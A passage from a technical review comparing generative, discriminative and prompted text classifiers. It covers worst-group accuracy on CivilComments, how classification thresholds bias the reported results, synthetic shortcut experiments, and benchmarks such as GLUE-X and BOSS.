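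To check whether the learning signal lasts, they measured gradients, which determine how strongly each example changes the weights. They trained both kinds of classifier on CivilComments, treated toxic comments that mention Black people as the minority group, and compared that group's gradients with the majority's. In the discriminative classifier, the majority's gradients soon fell almost to zero, and the minority's started high but also shrank. In the generative classifier, both groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training.

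So the signal lasts, but it may not be about toxicity. Li and colleagues note that a generative classifier's gradient for a single text never reaches zero, because the network can always make that text slightly more probable. Much of the remaining gradient could come from ordinary word prediction, such as learning which preposition follows a verb.

### Li and colleagues' results

CivilComments has about 450,000 comments, each annotated with which of eight demographic identities it mentions. Combining the eight identities with the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, gives 16 test groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims (*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, 2021). The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) uses average accuracy as the in-distribution (ID) score and the lowest group accuracy as the out-of-distribution score. Both scores use comments from the same source, so the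 dataset tests whether a classifier relies on shortcuts, not how well it handles unfamiliar text.

Li and colleagues trained all their text classifiers from scratch:

| Classifier | Architecture | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Decoder | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Pseudo-generative (label last) | Decoder | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Generative (label first) | Decoder | 79.8% | 61.4% |
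| Discriminative | Encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, labels balanced in training | Encoder | 90.1% | 58.1% |

The three decoders have the same architecture and number of weights. Changing the objective from p(y|x) to p(x|y) raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. Training the discriminative decoder to predict the text in addition to the label had no effect, so the classifier has to use p(x|y) to choose the label, not just learn to predict text.

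This result is less impressive when compared with the encoders' results. Replacing the discriminative decoder with a discriminative encoder raised worst-group accuracy by 17.6 points. Training the encoder on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples raised it to 58.1 percent, only 3.3 points below the generative classifier. The generative classifier's ID accuracy was also more than 10 points lower than either encoder's.

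CivilComments was the only text dataset among Li and colleagues' five main benchmarks. On the other four, which were image datasets, they compared discriminative networks with diffusion models trained to generate images for each label. The diffusion models had the highest out-of-distribution or worst-group accuracy on all four. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, the diffusion model's worst-group accuracy was 79.4 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for the best discriminative method. Its in-distribution accuracy was also higher, at 96.8 percent against 90.8 percent.

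The advantage on images is not limited to diffusion models. *Revisiting AR Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) reports that a classifier that predicts images piece by piece, averaging its results over several prediction orders, is much faster than diffusion classifiers and more accurate on familiar and shifted images. Text classifiers may not benefit in the same way, since the diffusion models on Waterbirds improved on both measures while the CivilComments classifier lost a lot of ID accuracy.

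### What the CivilComments score measures

A low worst-group score is usually taken as a sign that a classifier relies on mentions of demographic groups. The label frequencies suggest a simpler explanation. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give these counts for the training data:

| Comments | Not toxic | Toxic | Share toxic |
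|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a listed identity | 90,337 | 17,784 | 16.4% |
| Mention none | 148,186 | 12,731 | 7.9% |
| All | 238,523 | 30,515 | 11.3% |

Comments that mention an identity are twice as likely to be toxic as those that don't, but five in six of them are still harmless. A classifier that used only whether a comment mentions an identity would maximise its overall accuracy by always predicting *not toxic*, which would give it zero accuracy on every toxic group.

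A classifier that treats any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity should be more likely to catch toxic comments that contain one, so this shortcut is unlikely to explain why it misses such comments, though individual identities may differ from the overall pattern. Wrongly flagging harmless comments that mention an identity would be much better evidence of the shortcut.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that the imbalance in this test is mostly between labels. For each of the eight identities, non-toxic comments far outnumber toxic ones. In Waterbirds, by contrast, each type of bird usually appears against one background and rarely against the other, so balancing the labels does not remove the shortcut.

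Idrissi and colleagues' results with pre-trained BERT also fit this explanation. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.3 percent. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised it to 67.5 percent, and balancing the identities as well raised it to 72.0 percent. More than half of the improvement came from balancing the labels. However, when they balanced the labels by discarding non-toxic comments instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.2 percent, lower than with ordinary training.

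### Did the threshold move?

Li and colleagues' generative classifier could have gained worst-group accuracy simply by answering *toxic* more often. Its ID accuracy shows that it does so.

About 11.4 percent of the test comments are toxic, and the generative classifier mislabels 20.2 percent of all comments. Even if it missed every toxic comment, at least 8.8 percent of all comments would have to be harmless ones that it labels *toxic*. The discriminative decoder mislabels only 8.6 percent of all comments, counting both kinds of error.

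The true number of false alarms is probably higher. The generative classifier catches at least 61.4 percent of the toxic comments in each test group. If it does as well on toxic comments that mention no identity, the toxic comments it misses make up at most 4.4 percent of the total. False alarms then make up at least 15.8 percent of all comments, or about 18 percent of the harmless ones.

To see how much a threshold can change these scores, suppose a classifier gives each comment a toxicity score. The toxicity scores are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless comments and 2 for toxic ones.

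| Threshold for answering *toxic* | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 48% | 2% | 92.3% |
| 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 84.1% |

Lowering the threshold reduces overall accuracy by 8 points and raises accuracy on toxic comments by 36 points, without changing the classifier's scores. When Li and colleagues switched from a discriminative to a generative decoder, overall accuracy fell by 11.6 points and accuracy on the worst group rose by 25.7. A discriminative classifier with a lower threshold might do as well as the generative decoder or better, but they did not test one.

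They also plot worst-group accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, and their generative classifiers lie above the discriminative trend on CivilComments. They interpret this as effective robustness. But lowering the threshold for labeling a comment toxic can also lift a classifier above the trend, because it raises accuracy on toxic comments while reducing overall accuracy.

Two of their choices favour the answer *toxic*. One may be leaving out the prior, p(y), which is how common each label is. Their general algorithm multiplies p(x|y) by p(y), but they describe the text classifier as picking the label that makes the text most probable, without using p(y). If they did leave out the prior, they multiplied the odds of *toxic* by almost 8 (88.7/11.3, the ratio of non-toxic to toxic comments). A comment with a true 24 percent chance of being toxic would then appear to have a 71 percent chance.

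The other is model selection. They kept the version with the best class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels. On this measure, catching 1 percent more of the toxic comments makes up for flagging 1 percent more of the harmless ones, even though there are eight times as many harmless comments. The same rule applied to the discriminative classifiers, but they all stayed above 87 percent ID accuracy, so none flagged nearly as many harmless comments.

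### The opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) conclude in a workshop paper, *Generative vs Discriminative?*, that generative text classifiers can rely on shortcuts more than discriminative ones. Several of them also worked on the 2025 comparison of Transformers trained from scratch.

Their first text experiment makes writing style a shortcut for sentiment. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or in the style of Shakespeare. For example, the slang version of a sentence about an "edgy thriller" included the phrase "lowkey intense", and the Shakespearean version included "A tale most daring". In the most extreme training set, 90 percent of the positive sentences were in slang and 90 percent of the negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random.

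Generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every strength of the shortcut. This included the 50/50 split, where style carries no information about sentiment, so the shortcut can't explain the difference there. But the difference grew as the shortcut became stronger, which suggests that GPT-2 relied on style more than BERT did. In the 90/10 condition, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was close to zero and BERT's was about 27 percent.

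However, the overall accuracies that Kasa and colleagues report, about 90 percent for both models, do not fit this test. With styles assigned at random, each combination of style and sentiment makes up about a quarter of the test set, so a model that gets one combination entirely wrong can't exceed about 75 percent. A model that used only style would score 90 percent on text that kept the 90/10 pairing, so the overall figures may come from such text.

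For CivilComments, they trained models of three sizes from scratch, with about 3, 30 and 120 million weights, and also fine-tuned pre-trained ones. The table gives overall accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, generative | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
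| GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| BERT-style, pseudo-generative | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

Generative GPT-2 has the lowest worst-group accuracy in every column, though it ties with the pseudo-generative BERT-style model in the first. Among the medium and large models, both pseudo-generative versions beat the discriminative one. Kasa and colleagues suggest that shortcuts do less harm when a model predicts the label directly than when it scores the whole text under each label. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, the pseudo-generative decoder did no better than the discriminative one.

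### Shortcut use or poor detection?

The score of zero for the small generative model looks like an extreme case of shortcut use, but it isn't. Suppose a classifier always answers *not toxic*. Its accuracy equals the share of non-toxic comments, a = 0.886. For the label *not toxic*, its precision (how often its answer is right) is a and its recall (how many of the relevant comments it finds) is 1, so the F1 score is 2a/(1 + a) = 0.94. For *toxic*, the F1 score is 0. Weighting the two by how common the labels are gives

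weighted F1 = a × 2a/(1 + a) ≈ 0.833

Kasa and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.886, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of 0 for both the small generative model and the small BERT-style model. These scores suggest that both models gave every comment the same label, in which case their predictions did not depend on demographic mentions or anything else in the text.

Accuracy and weighted F1 can also show what the larger models did. Let A be the accuracy and t the share of all comments that are toxic and correctly labelled. Then

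F1 for *toxic* = 2t / (2t + 1 − A)

F1 for *not toxic* = 2(A − t) / (2(A − t) + 1 − A)

Weighting these by 0.114 and 0.886 has to give the reported weighted F1, which determines t. For pre-trained generative GPT-2, A is 0.883 and the weighted F1 is 0.876, so t is about 0.042. The model therefore catches 0.042/0.114, or about 37 percent, of the toxic comments. The same calculation for other models gives these estimates, which rounding in the published scores could change by about two points:

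| Classifier | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large BERT, discriminative | 50% | 3% | 42.2% |
| Large GPT-2, generative | 42% | 4% | 36.7% |
| Large GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 60% | 4% | 54.0% |
| Pre-trained BERT, discriminative | 55% | 2% | 44.8% |
| Pre-trained GPT-2, generative | 37% | 5% | 32.8% |
| Pre-trained GPT-2, pseudo-generative | 54% | 3% | 40.6% |

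Generative GPT-2 catches fewer toxic comments than BERT and flags more harmless ones. It is worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

Worst-group accuracy largely follows the share of toxic comments a model catches. It is about 11 points below that share for pre-trained BERT, but only about 4 points below it for pre-trained generative GPT-2. If GPT-2 relied more on demographic mentions, its accuracy on toxic comments should vary more between groups than BERT's, not less. These results show that generative GPT-2 is a weaker toxicity classifier, but they are poor evidence that it relies more on shortcuts. The experiment with writing styles is better evidence for that.

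### Why the two studies disagree

The most similar generative classifiers in the two studies are Li and colleagues' decoder, with 42 million weights, and Kasa and colleagues' medium GPT-2, with 30 million. Both started from random weights:

| Generative classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, medium | 89.7% | 27.1% |

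One classifier has much higher overall accuracy and the other has much higher worst-group accuracy, as we would expect if they used different thresholds. Leaving out the prior can't fully explain the difference, because Kasa and colleagues also treat the labels as equally common, yet their model still favours *not toxic*. Its training data contained so few toxic comments that it may have learned less about how they are written. It would then assign most texts a lower probability after the label *toxic*.

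Model selection is a more likely explanation. Kasa and colleagues chose checkpoints by weighted F1, in which *not toxic* counts almost eight times as much as *toxic*, while Li and colleagues gave both labels equal weight. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing models by average rather than worst-group accuracy lowered ordinary classifiers' worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets.

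The models Kasa and colleagues compared also differ in architecture, since they set a generative decoder against a discriminative encoder and did not test GPT-2 with a classification head. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a discriminative decoder had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7 percent, about the same as Kasa and colleagues' large generative decoder. Some of GPT-2's deficit may therefore come from its decoder architecture. But the pseudo-generative GPT-2 reached 54.0 percent, so a decoder can do better.

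Pre-training explains little of the conflict, because generative GPT-2 trails BERT with or without pre-training. It seems to make only a small difference to discriminative encoders. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 56.0 percent for pre-trained DistilBERT. Li and colleagues' encoder, which has the same architecture but started from random weights, reached 53.3 percent.

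Random variation is another concern, since Kasa and colleagues used a single seed for their text experiments. When Idrissi and colleagues ran ordinary training of BERT on CivilComments five times, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If other models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Generative GPT-2's deficits of 16 points at medium size and 12 points with pre-training are too large to be due to chance. Chance could explain its 5.5-point deficit at large size and the 3.3-point lead over the balanced encoder that Li and colleagues reported.

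Researchers could test these explanations by adjusting every classifier to flag the same share of harmless comments and then comparing accuracy on each toxic group. Neither team did this, and no later study seems to have done so for text.

### Two experiments with artificial data

Both teams also ran experiments on artificial data, where they knew which feature was the shortcut. They again reached opposite conclusions, but the reasons are easier to see here.

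In Li and colleagues' version, the label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut is yB in 90 percent of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size.
- About a thousand noise features have nothing to do with the label.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone identifies the label almost perfectly. It has the wrong sign only about once in 10¹¹ examples.

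They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the normal-distribution method from Efron's comparison. LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression put considerable weight on it until it had thousands of examples. The two had similar ID accuracy, but LDA did much better on examples where the shortcut was misleading.

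LDA's formula explains why. With unlimited data and independent features, the weight of each feature is the difference between its means under the two labels, divided by its variance within a label. For the core feature, this is

2 / 0.15² = 88.9

The shortcut averages 0.8B under one label and −0.8B under the other, and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is

1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.4 / B

Multiplying each weight by a typical value of its feature (1 for the core feature, B for the shortcut) gives contributions of 88.9 from the core feature and 4.4 from the shortcut. This 20 to 1 ratio is the same for any B.

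When there are more features than training examples, logistic regression can classify most examples with the shortcut and use the noise features to memorise the exceptions. It then fits the training data perfectly but fails on new examples where the shortcut is wrong.

LDA loses its advantage when the core feature is less reliable. When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The core feature's contribution falls to 2/0.36 = 5.6, only somewhat more than the shortcut's 4.4. The correct contribution for a shortcut that is right 90 percent of the time is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, which logistic regression would learn with unlimited data. LDA doubles it because it treats a two-valued feature as normally distributed. With these weights, LDA would correctly classify 63 percent of the examples where the shortcut points to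 the wrong class, and logistic regression 84 percent.

Li and colleagues compared LDA and logistic regression with 32 training examples, varying B, σ and the variance of the noise, and concluded that neither method is always better. LDA was usually better both in-distribution and out-of-distribution when the noise was strong, and logistic regression was better on both when it was weak. In between, logistic regression was better in-distribution and LDA was better out-of-distribution, while the reverse was very rare.

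Kasa and colleagues object that LDA has an unfair advantage because a formula gives its weights directly, while logistic regression has to find its weights step by step. They instead used gradient descent to train two small neural networks, a discriminative one with 17,410 weights and a generative one, MADE, with 18,440. MADE predicts a normal distribution for each feature from the label and the preceding features. The shortcut again agreed with the label 90 percent of the time.

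The discriminative network was more accurate than MADE overall and on the worst group, and more training data did not close the gap. As the researchers added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network lost little. Two small Transformers, one generative and one discriminative, showed a similar pattern.

Li and colleagues used over a thousand noise features, which gave logistic regression plenty of noise to memorise. Kasa and colleagues used between 2 and 64, so their discriminative network had much less to memorise. They may have been testing under conditions where Li and colleagues also found that discriminative classifiers win. Like LDA, MADE has to describe the shortcut's values under each label with a single normal distribution, even though they cluster around two points. This exaggerates how informative the shortcut is.

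The results still conflict on noise, which helped LDA relative to logistic regression but hurt MADE. In principle, noise that is the same under both labels should cancel out when a generative classifier compares the two labels, so MADE's near-failure suggests that it had not learned the noise distribution accurately. Small errors on the many neutral words in a comment could hurt a language model in the same way.

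## Large models that classify from a prompt

A large decoder model can classify text without fine-tuning if its prompt describes the task. In tests from 2026, small fine-tuned classifiers tend to match or beat prompted models on text from the classifiers' training source, but the prompted models tend to do better on text from other sources. The prompted models are usually many times larger, though. When researchers prompt and fine-tune the same model, prompting has no consistent advantage on unfamiliar text.

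### From a prompt to a label

To classify a review by in-context learning, one might write "Is this review positive or negative?", add the review and end with "Answer:". The model then predicts the next token, as it did in pre-training. This prompt is zero-shot, while a few-shot prompt also includes some labelled reviews, called demonstrations.

Somebody has to decide which words stand for the labels. This mapping is called a verbalizer, written v. Suppose the review is "The battery drains fast but the screen is gorgeous." and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "negative" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.25. Counting only the two label words, the review has a 0.60/0.75 = 80 percent chance of being positive. In general,

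p(y|x) = P(v(y) | prompt, x) / Σ_y′ P(v(y′) | prompt, x)

Prompting a model for a label is discriminative classification, as with T5, even though the output is a word. A prompted GPT-5 is therefore in the same category as BERT with a classification head, despite its generative pre-training. Users of commercial models often read the label from the written answer. If the model writes reasoning first, that reasoning also depends on the review, so the label still comes from p(y|x).

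Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can't learn shortcuts from a labelled training set the way BERT learns to rely on word overlap when fine-tuned on MNLI. Shortcuts can still come from the pre-training text or from the examples in the prompt.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares trained classifiers of 400 million weights with a prompted model of 8 billion at deciding whether a prompt written for a chatbot is safe. Every trained classifier scored higher than the prompted model on prompts like the training data, but lower on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The trained classifiers also flagged many more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the jailbreak score is the share of attacks caught, changing the classifiers' threshold would not fix both problems, because a threshold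 that caught more attacks would also flag more harmless prompts.

*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Italian medical text. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2 billion weights each and tested them on six datasets left out of training. On these datasets, the fine-tuned models outperformed their original versions given four demonstrations, but by much less than on familiar datasets. They still did worse than Qwen3-32B, a far larger model that received only four demonstrations.

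On familiar text, fine-tuned encoders often do at least as well as prompted large models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) finds that BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT match or exceed prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and Wikipedia categories, at much lower cost. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found the same result on most of its 16 datasets.

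Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, tested larger commercial models on two sentiment datasets, with no demonstrations:

| Prompted model | SST-2 | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 97.4% |

Their encoder baselines score far lower, with BERT at 70.9 percent on SST-2, but they trained these on only 16 examples per label. When fine-tuned on the full training set, BERT-base scores 92.9 percent and ELECTRA-large 97.2 percent in the GLUE-X results. Their SST-2 test set has 872 sentences, the same number as the validation set GLUE-X uses, so the scores are probably comparable. If they are, ELECTRA-large labelled four more sentences correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

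All four prompted models score higher on Amazon reviews than RoBERTa did in the experiments by Harkare and colleagues, although the two studies used different samples of reviews. RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 93.8 after training on film reviews and 95.4 after training on Amazon reviews. Good models can differ only slightly on sentiment in reviews.

Labels that follow a dataset's own conventions are harder to explain in a prompt. Dai and colleagues also used a set of filmed dialogues with 30 labels for the speaker's intent. The best prompted model reached 55.9 percent, while two encoder-based models trained on the dataset reached about 60.6 percent.

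A large model can also be fine-tuned on many tasks at once and then prompted for a new one, so fine-tuning doesn't have to limit it to one source. Dai and colleagues did this with Gemma-4-26B. They gave each label an arbitrary token and reshuffled the tokens between training examples, so the model had to use the label descriptions in the prompt. It scored 95.8 percent on SST-2 and 96.6 percent on Amazon reviews without training on either. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that a model trained on many hate-speech tasks written as instructions was competitive with the best encoder-based systems, and often better.

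Demonstrations from the wrong source can lower accuracy. In *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025) tested six families of open models, using either demonstrations that differed from the test texts in domain or dialect, or tests designed to mislead the model. Accuracy dropped significantly, and adding more demonstrations lowered it further. Replacing the demonstrations with a description of the target texts restored accuracy to the level of few-shot prompting with matching examples. For tweets, the description might say that the texts are short, informal posts.

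### What counts as out-of-distribution?

The usual definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) text depends on labelled training examples, which a zero-shot model doesn't have. One could compare the test text with the pre-training text instead, but the developers of most commercial models don't disclose that text. With a few-shot prompt, one can at least say whether the test text comes from the same source as the demonstrations, as Hatanpää and colleagues did.

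Some researchers assume that their test sets are unfamiliar to the model, as Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) do with Flipkart product reviews and a set of medical cases in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. Both datasets were already public, and GLUE-X also uses Flipkart reviews as a test. Product reviews are common on the web, so a model could have learned a great deal about them without seeing these particular ones.

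A possible substitute is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) treats high perplexity as a sign of distribution shift, because pre-training data come from too many sources to compare with new text directly. It uses demonstrations with wrong answers as a stand-in for unfamiliar text, since these should also raise perplexity. But a wrong answer to a familiar question is a different problem from a new kind of text, and because both can raise perplexity, it can't show which one a model has trouble with.

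Yuan and colleagues argue that the only shift one can be sure of is a shift in time, so tests should use data released after the model's pre-training text was collected. SST-2 and the Amazon reviews were released about a decade too early for this. A high score on them shows that a model labels these texts well, but not how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on GLUE-X

The first comparisons between prompted and fine-tuned models on these benchmarks date from 2023. Yang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3) and gpt-3.5-turbo (GPT-3.5), on 1,000 texts per task. The prompt contained one in-distribution (ID) example for each label.

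| | ID average | OOD average | Gap in points | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 87.10 | 80.14 | 7.0 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3, prompted | 76.49 | 64.98 | 11.5 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.5 | 14.7% |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.6 | 16.3% |

The published comparison treats two different measures as the same, setting the models' gaps of 11.5 points beside a relative decay of 7.82 percent for human annotators. When decay is calculated the same way for all, the prompted models' decay is nearly twice the annotators' and slightly less than ELECTRA-large's.

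Another error makes GPT-3.5 look closer to ELECTRA-large than it was. The table of prompted models lists ELECTRA-large's OOD average as 69.68, but the eight task scores in that row average 74.7, which puts GPT-3.5 almost 8 points behind instead of 3.

The small difference in relative decay nearly disappears without CoLA, the grammar task with the unusual scale. GPT-3 then decays by 12.3 percent, GPT-3.5 by 11.8 and ELECTRA-large by 12.5. GPT-3.5 lost nothing on sentiment, scoring 95.8 on SST-2 and 95.9 on the other reviews, but fell from 82.7 to 66.2 on RTE.

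The prompted models score higher on OOD text than their ID scores would predict. The trend line for the 19 fine-tuned models, extended slightly downwards, gives an OOD score of about 60.5 for a model with GPT-3.5's ID average. GPT-3.5 scored 66.9, and GPT-3 was also between 6 and 7 points above the line. But fine-tuning raises a model's ID score by teaching it patterns specific to one dataset, and the prompted models had only a few examples to learn from. They may be above the line more because they lack that advantage on ID text than because they are good at handling new text. Yang and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen GLUE-X data in training.

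### Prompted models on BOSS

BOSS, the benchmark with deliberately difficult OOD tests, gives prompted models a much clearer lead. Yuan and colleagues tested the same two OpenAI models and LLaMA-7B with demonstrations from the ID source. These are the ID scores followed by the averages over three OOD tests:

| Model | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.9 → 57.5 | 88.6 → 59.6 | 89.4 → 45.5 |
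| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 → 58.7 | 86.3 → 64.8 | 90.6 → 51.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, prompted | 84.3 → 52.3 | 89.7 → 47.8 | 39.8 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 84.6 → 73.7 | 78.2 → 68.3 | 71.2 → 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 87.8 → 72.5 | 60.2 → 70.4 | 68.1 → 49.5 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better for in-distribution text and prompted large models for out-of-distribution text. On sentiment, the two OpenAI models lead by about 14 points or more. But T5-3B is a fairer comparison than T5-large, because Yuan and colleagues chose the BOSS tests partly based on T5-large's failures. On inference, T5-3B falls between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On WANLI, one of the three inference tests, T5-3B scored 65.2 and GPT-3 scored 53.3.

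LLaMA-7B has more than twice as many weights as T5-3B, yet its out-of-distribution averages are lower on all three tasks. So prompting alone doesn't make a model robust, and the success of the OpenAI models must be partly due to their size or training.

Some of the toxicity scores are also misleading. LLaMA-7B scored 89.7 percent on CivilComments, where most comments are harmless, and 20.2 percent on AdvCivil, a damaged version of the dataset. T0-3B, a relative of T5 trained on many prompted tasks, scored 10.6 and 80.9 percent without demonstrations. On each test the two models' scores add up to about 100, as they would if LLaMA-7B called nearly every comment harmless and T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic. T0-3B would then have scored 70 points higher on AdvCivil only because a larger share of the comments there are toxic.

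The zero-shot results help estimate how much harder the other sentiment tests are than the Amazon reviews. Without any demonstrations, GPT-3.5 scored 85.6 on the Amazon reviews and averaged 73.3 on the three other tests, a gap of 12.4 points. It had no Amazon examples to adapt to, at least in its prompt, so the gap probably reflects harder texts. T5-large, which was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, had a gap of 33.5 points. If the difference in difficulty is the same for both models, it explains a little over a third of T5-large's gap, and fine-tuning explains much of the rest.

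Yuan and colleagues also tried demonstrations from the same source as each OOD test, but these didn't consistently help. GPT-3's accuracy on tweets, for example, fell from 68.9 to 65.1 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with Hatanpää and colleagues' later finding that mismatched demonstrations do harm, though the two teams used different models and tests.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

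Comparisons like these change both the method and the model. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) instead tested both methods on the same seven OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 examples from RTE or MNLI, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and tested it on the part of HANS where one sentence rearranges words from the other. They repeated this with ten random seeds and chose fine-tuned checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy.

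| Weights | Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, RTE examples | Fine-tuning's lead on HANS, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Below 6.7 billion parameters, prompting and fine-tuning scored within 3 points of each other. Comparing models of different sizes could easily give the false impression that prompting is better. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one by 11 points.

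Most of the prompted mid-sized models did little better than always giving the most common label, so fine-tuning's lead at those sizes is less impressive than it looks. The prompted models had not learned the task well enough to transfer it. At 30 billion weights, prompting works and fine-tuning no longer leads. The paraphrase experiment, from QQP to PAWS, was uninformative because hardly any model learned the task by either method.

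Comparing the two methods on sixteen examples is fair, but people usually fine-tune on far more. The OPT models can take in only 2,048 tokens, which 32 RTE examples already exceed, while fine-tuning has no such limit. With more examples, the larger fine-tuned models improved on HANS, while the smallest improved only on ID text. Mosbach and colleagues also found that 50 labelled HANS examples were enough to choose a good checkpoint of the 13-billion-weight model. Someone who can label 50 texts from the new source may therefore avoid some of the loss of accuracy.

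Two studies compare fine-tuning with prompting and get different results. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses artificial languages, whose sentences follow formal rules and are unlikely to appear in pre-training text. For most models, fine-tuning did better than prompting on the language used in the examples, but the two performed almost equally on increasingly different languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a different task, in which models grade other models' answers. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Latxa model made its grades slightly better for conciseness and readability but worse on most other criteria, and the paper recommends zero-shot prompting for unfamiliar domains. How much fine-tuning hurts performance on new text seems to depend on the task and on how much the model could already do.

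### Scoring the text in a prompt

A prompted model can also use the generative labelling rule. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, tested this with GPT-2-large. Their example is the review "A three-hour cinema master class." with the label phrases "It was great" and "It was terrible". A direct prompt puts the review first and compares the probabilities of the two phrases. A channel prompt puts each phrase first and compares the probabilities of the review. (The name comes from machine translation and, before that, from the theory of messages sent over a noisy line.)

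Direct prompts have a known weakness. If "It was great" is simply a more common phrase, the model may prefer it after any review. One remedy is to divide by the phrase's probability when there is no review. With exact probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(v(y)|x) / P(v(y)) = P(x|v(y)) / P(x)

The corrected direct prompt and the channel prompt would therefore always choose the same label. They differ in practice because GPT-2's predictions in the two orders don't quite agree.

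Min and colleagues compared the methods on eleven datasets covering sentiment, topics and question types. They varied the label phrases and the examples, and recorded both the average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst run. These are the means over all datasets, average first:

| Method | No examples | 16 examples in one prompt | 16 examples in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.5 / 34.9 | 38.5 / 29.1 | 41.4 / 31.4 |
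| Direct, corrected | 50.5 / 43.6 | 48.8 / 36.9 | 55.8 / 43.6 |
| Channel | 52.0 / 47.0 | 58.9 / 50.8 | 57.3 / 49.8 |

With all the examples in one prompt, the channel method beats plain direct prompting by 20 points. Most of that lead comes from direct prompting's bias towards certain phrases, because the best direct method that corrects for this bias is only 3.1 points behind the best channel method. The channel method is also more stable, leading by 7.2 points in the worst runs. On most datasets, though, the corrected direct method produced the single best run.

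The next experiment used prompt tuning, which places a few trainable vectors in front of the text and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The channel method's average lead grew to 13.3 points (61.7 against 48.4). Head tuning, which trains only the output layer for direct classification, came closer at 57.7.

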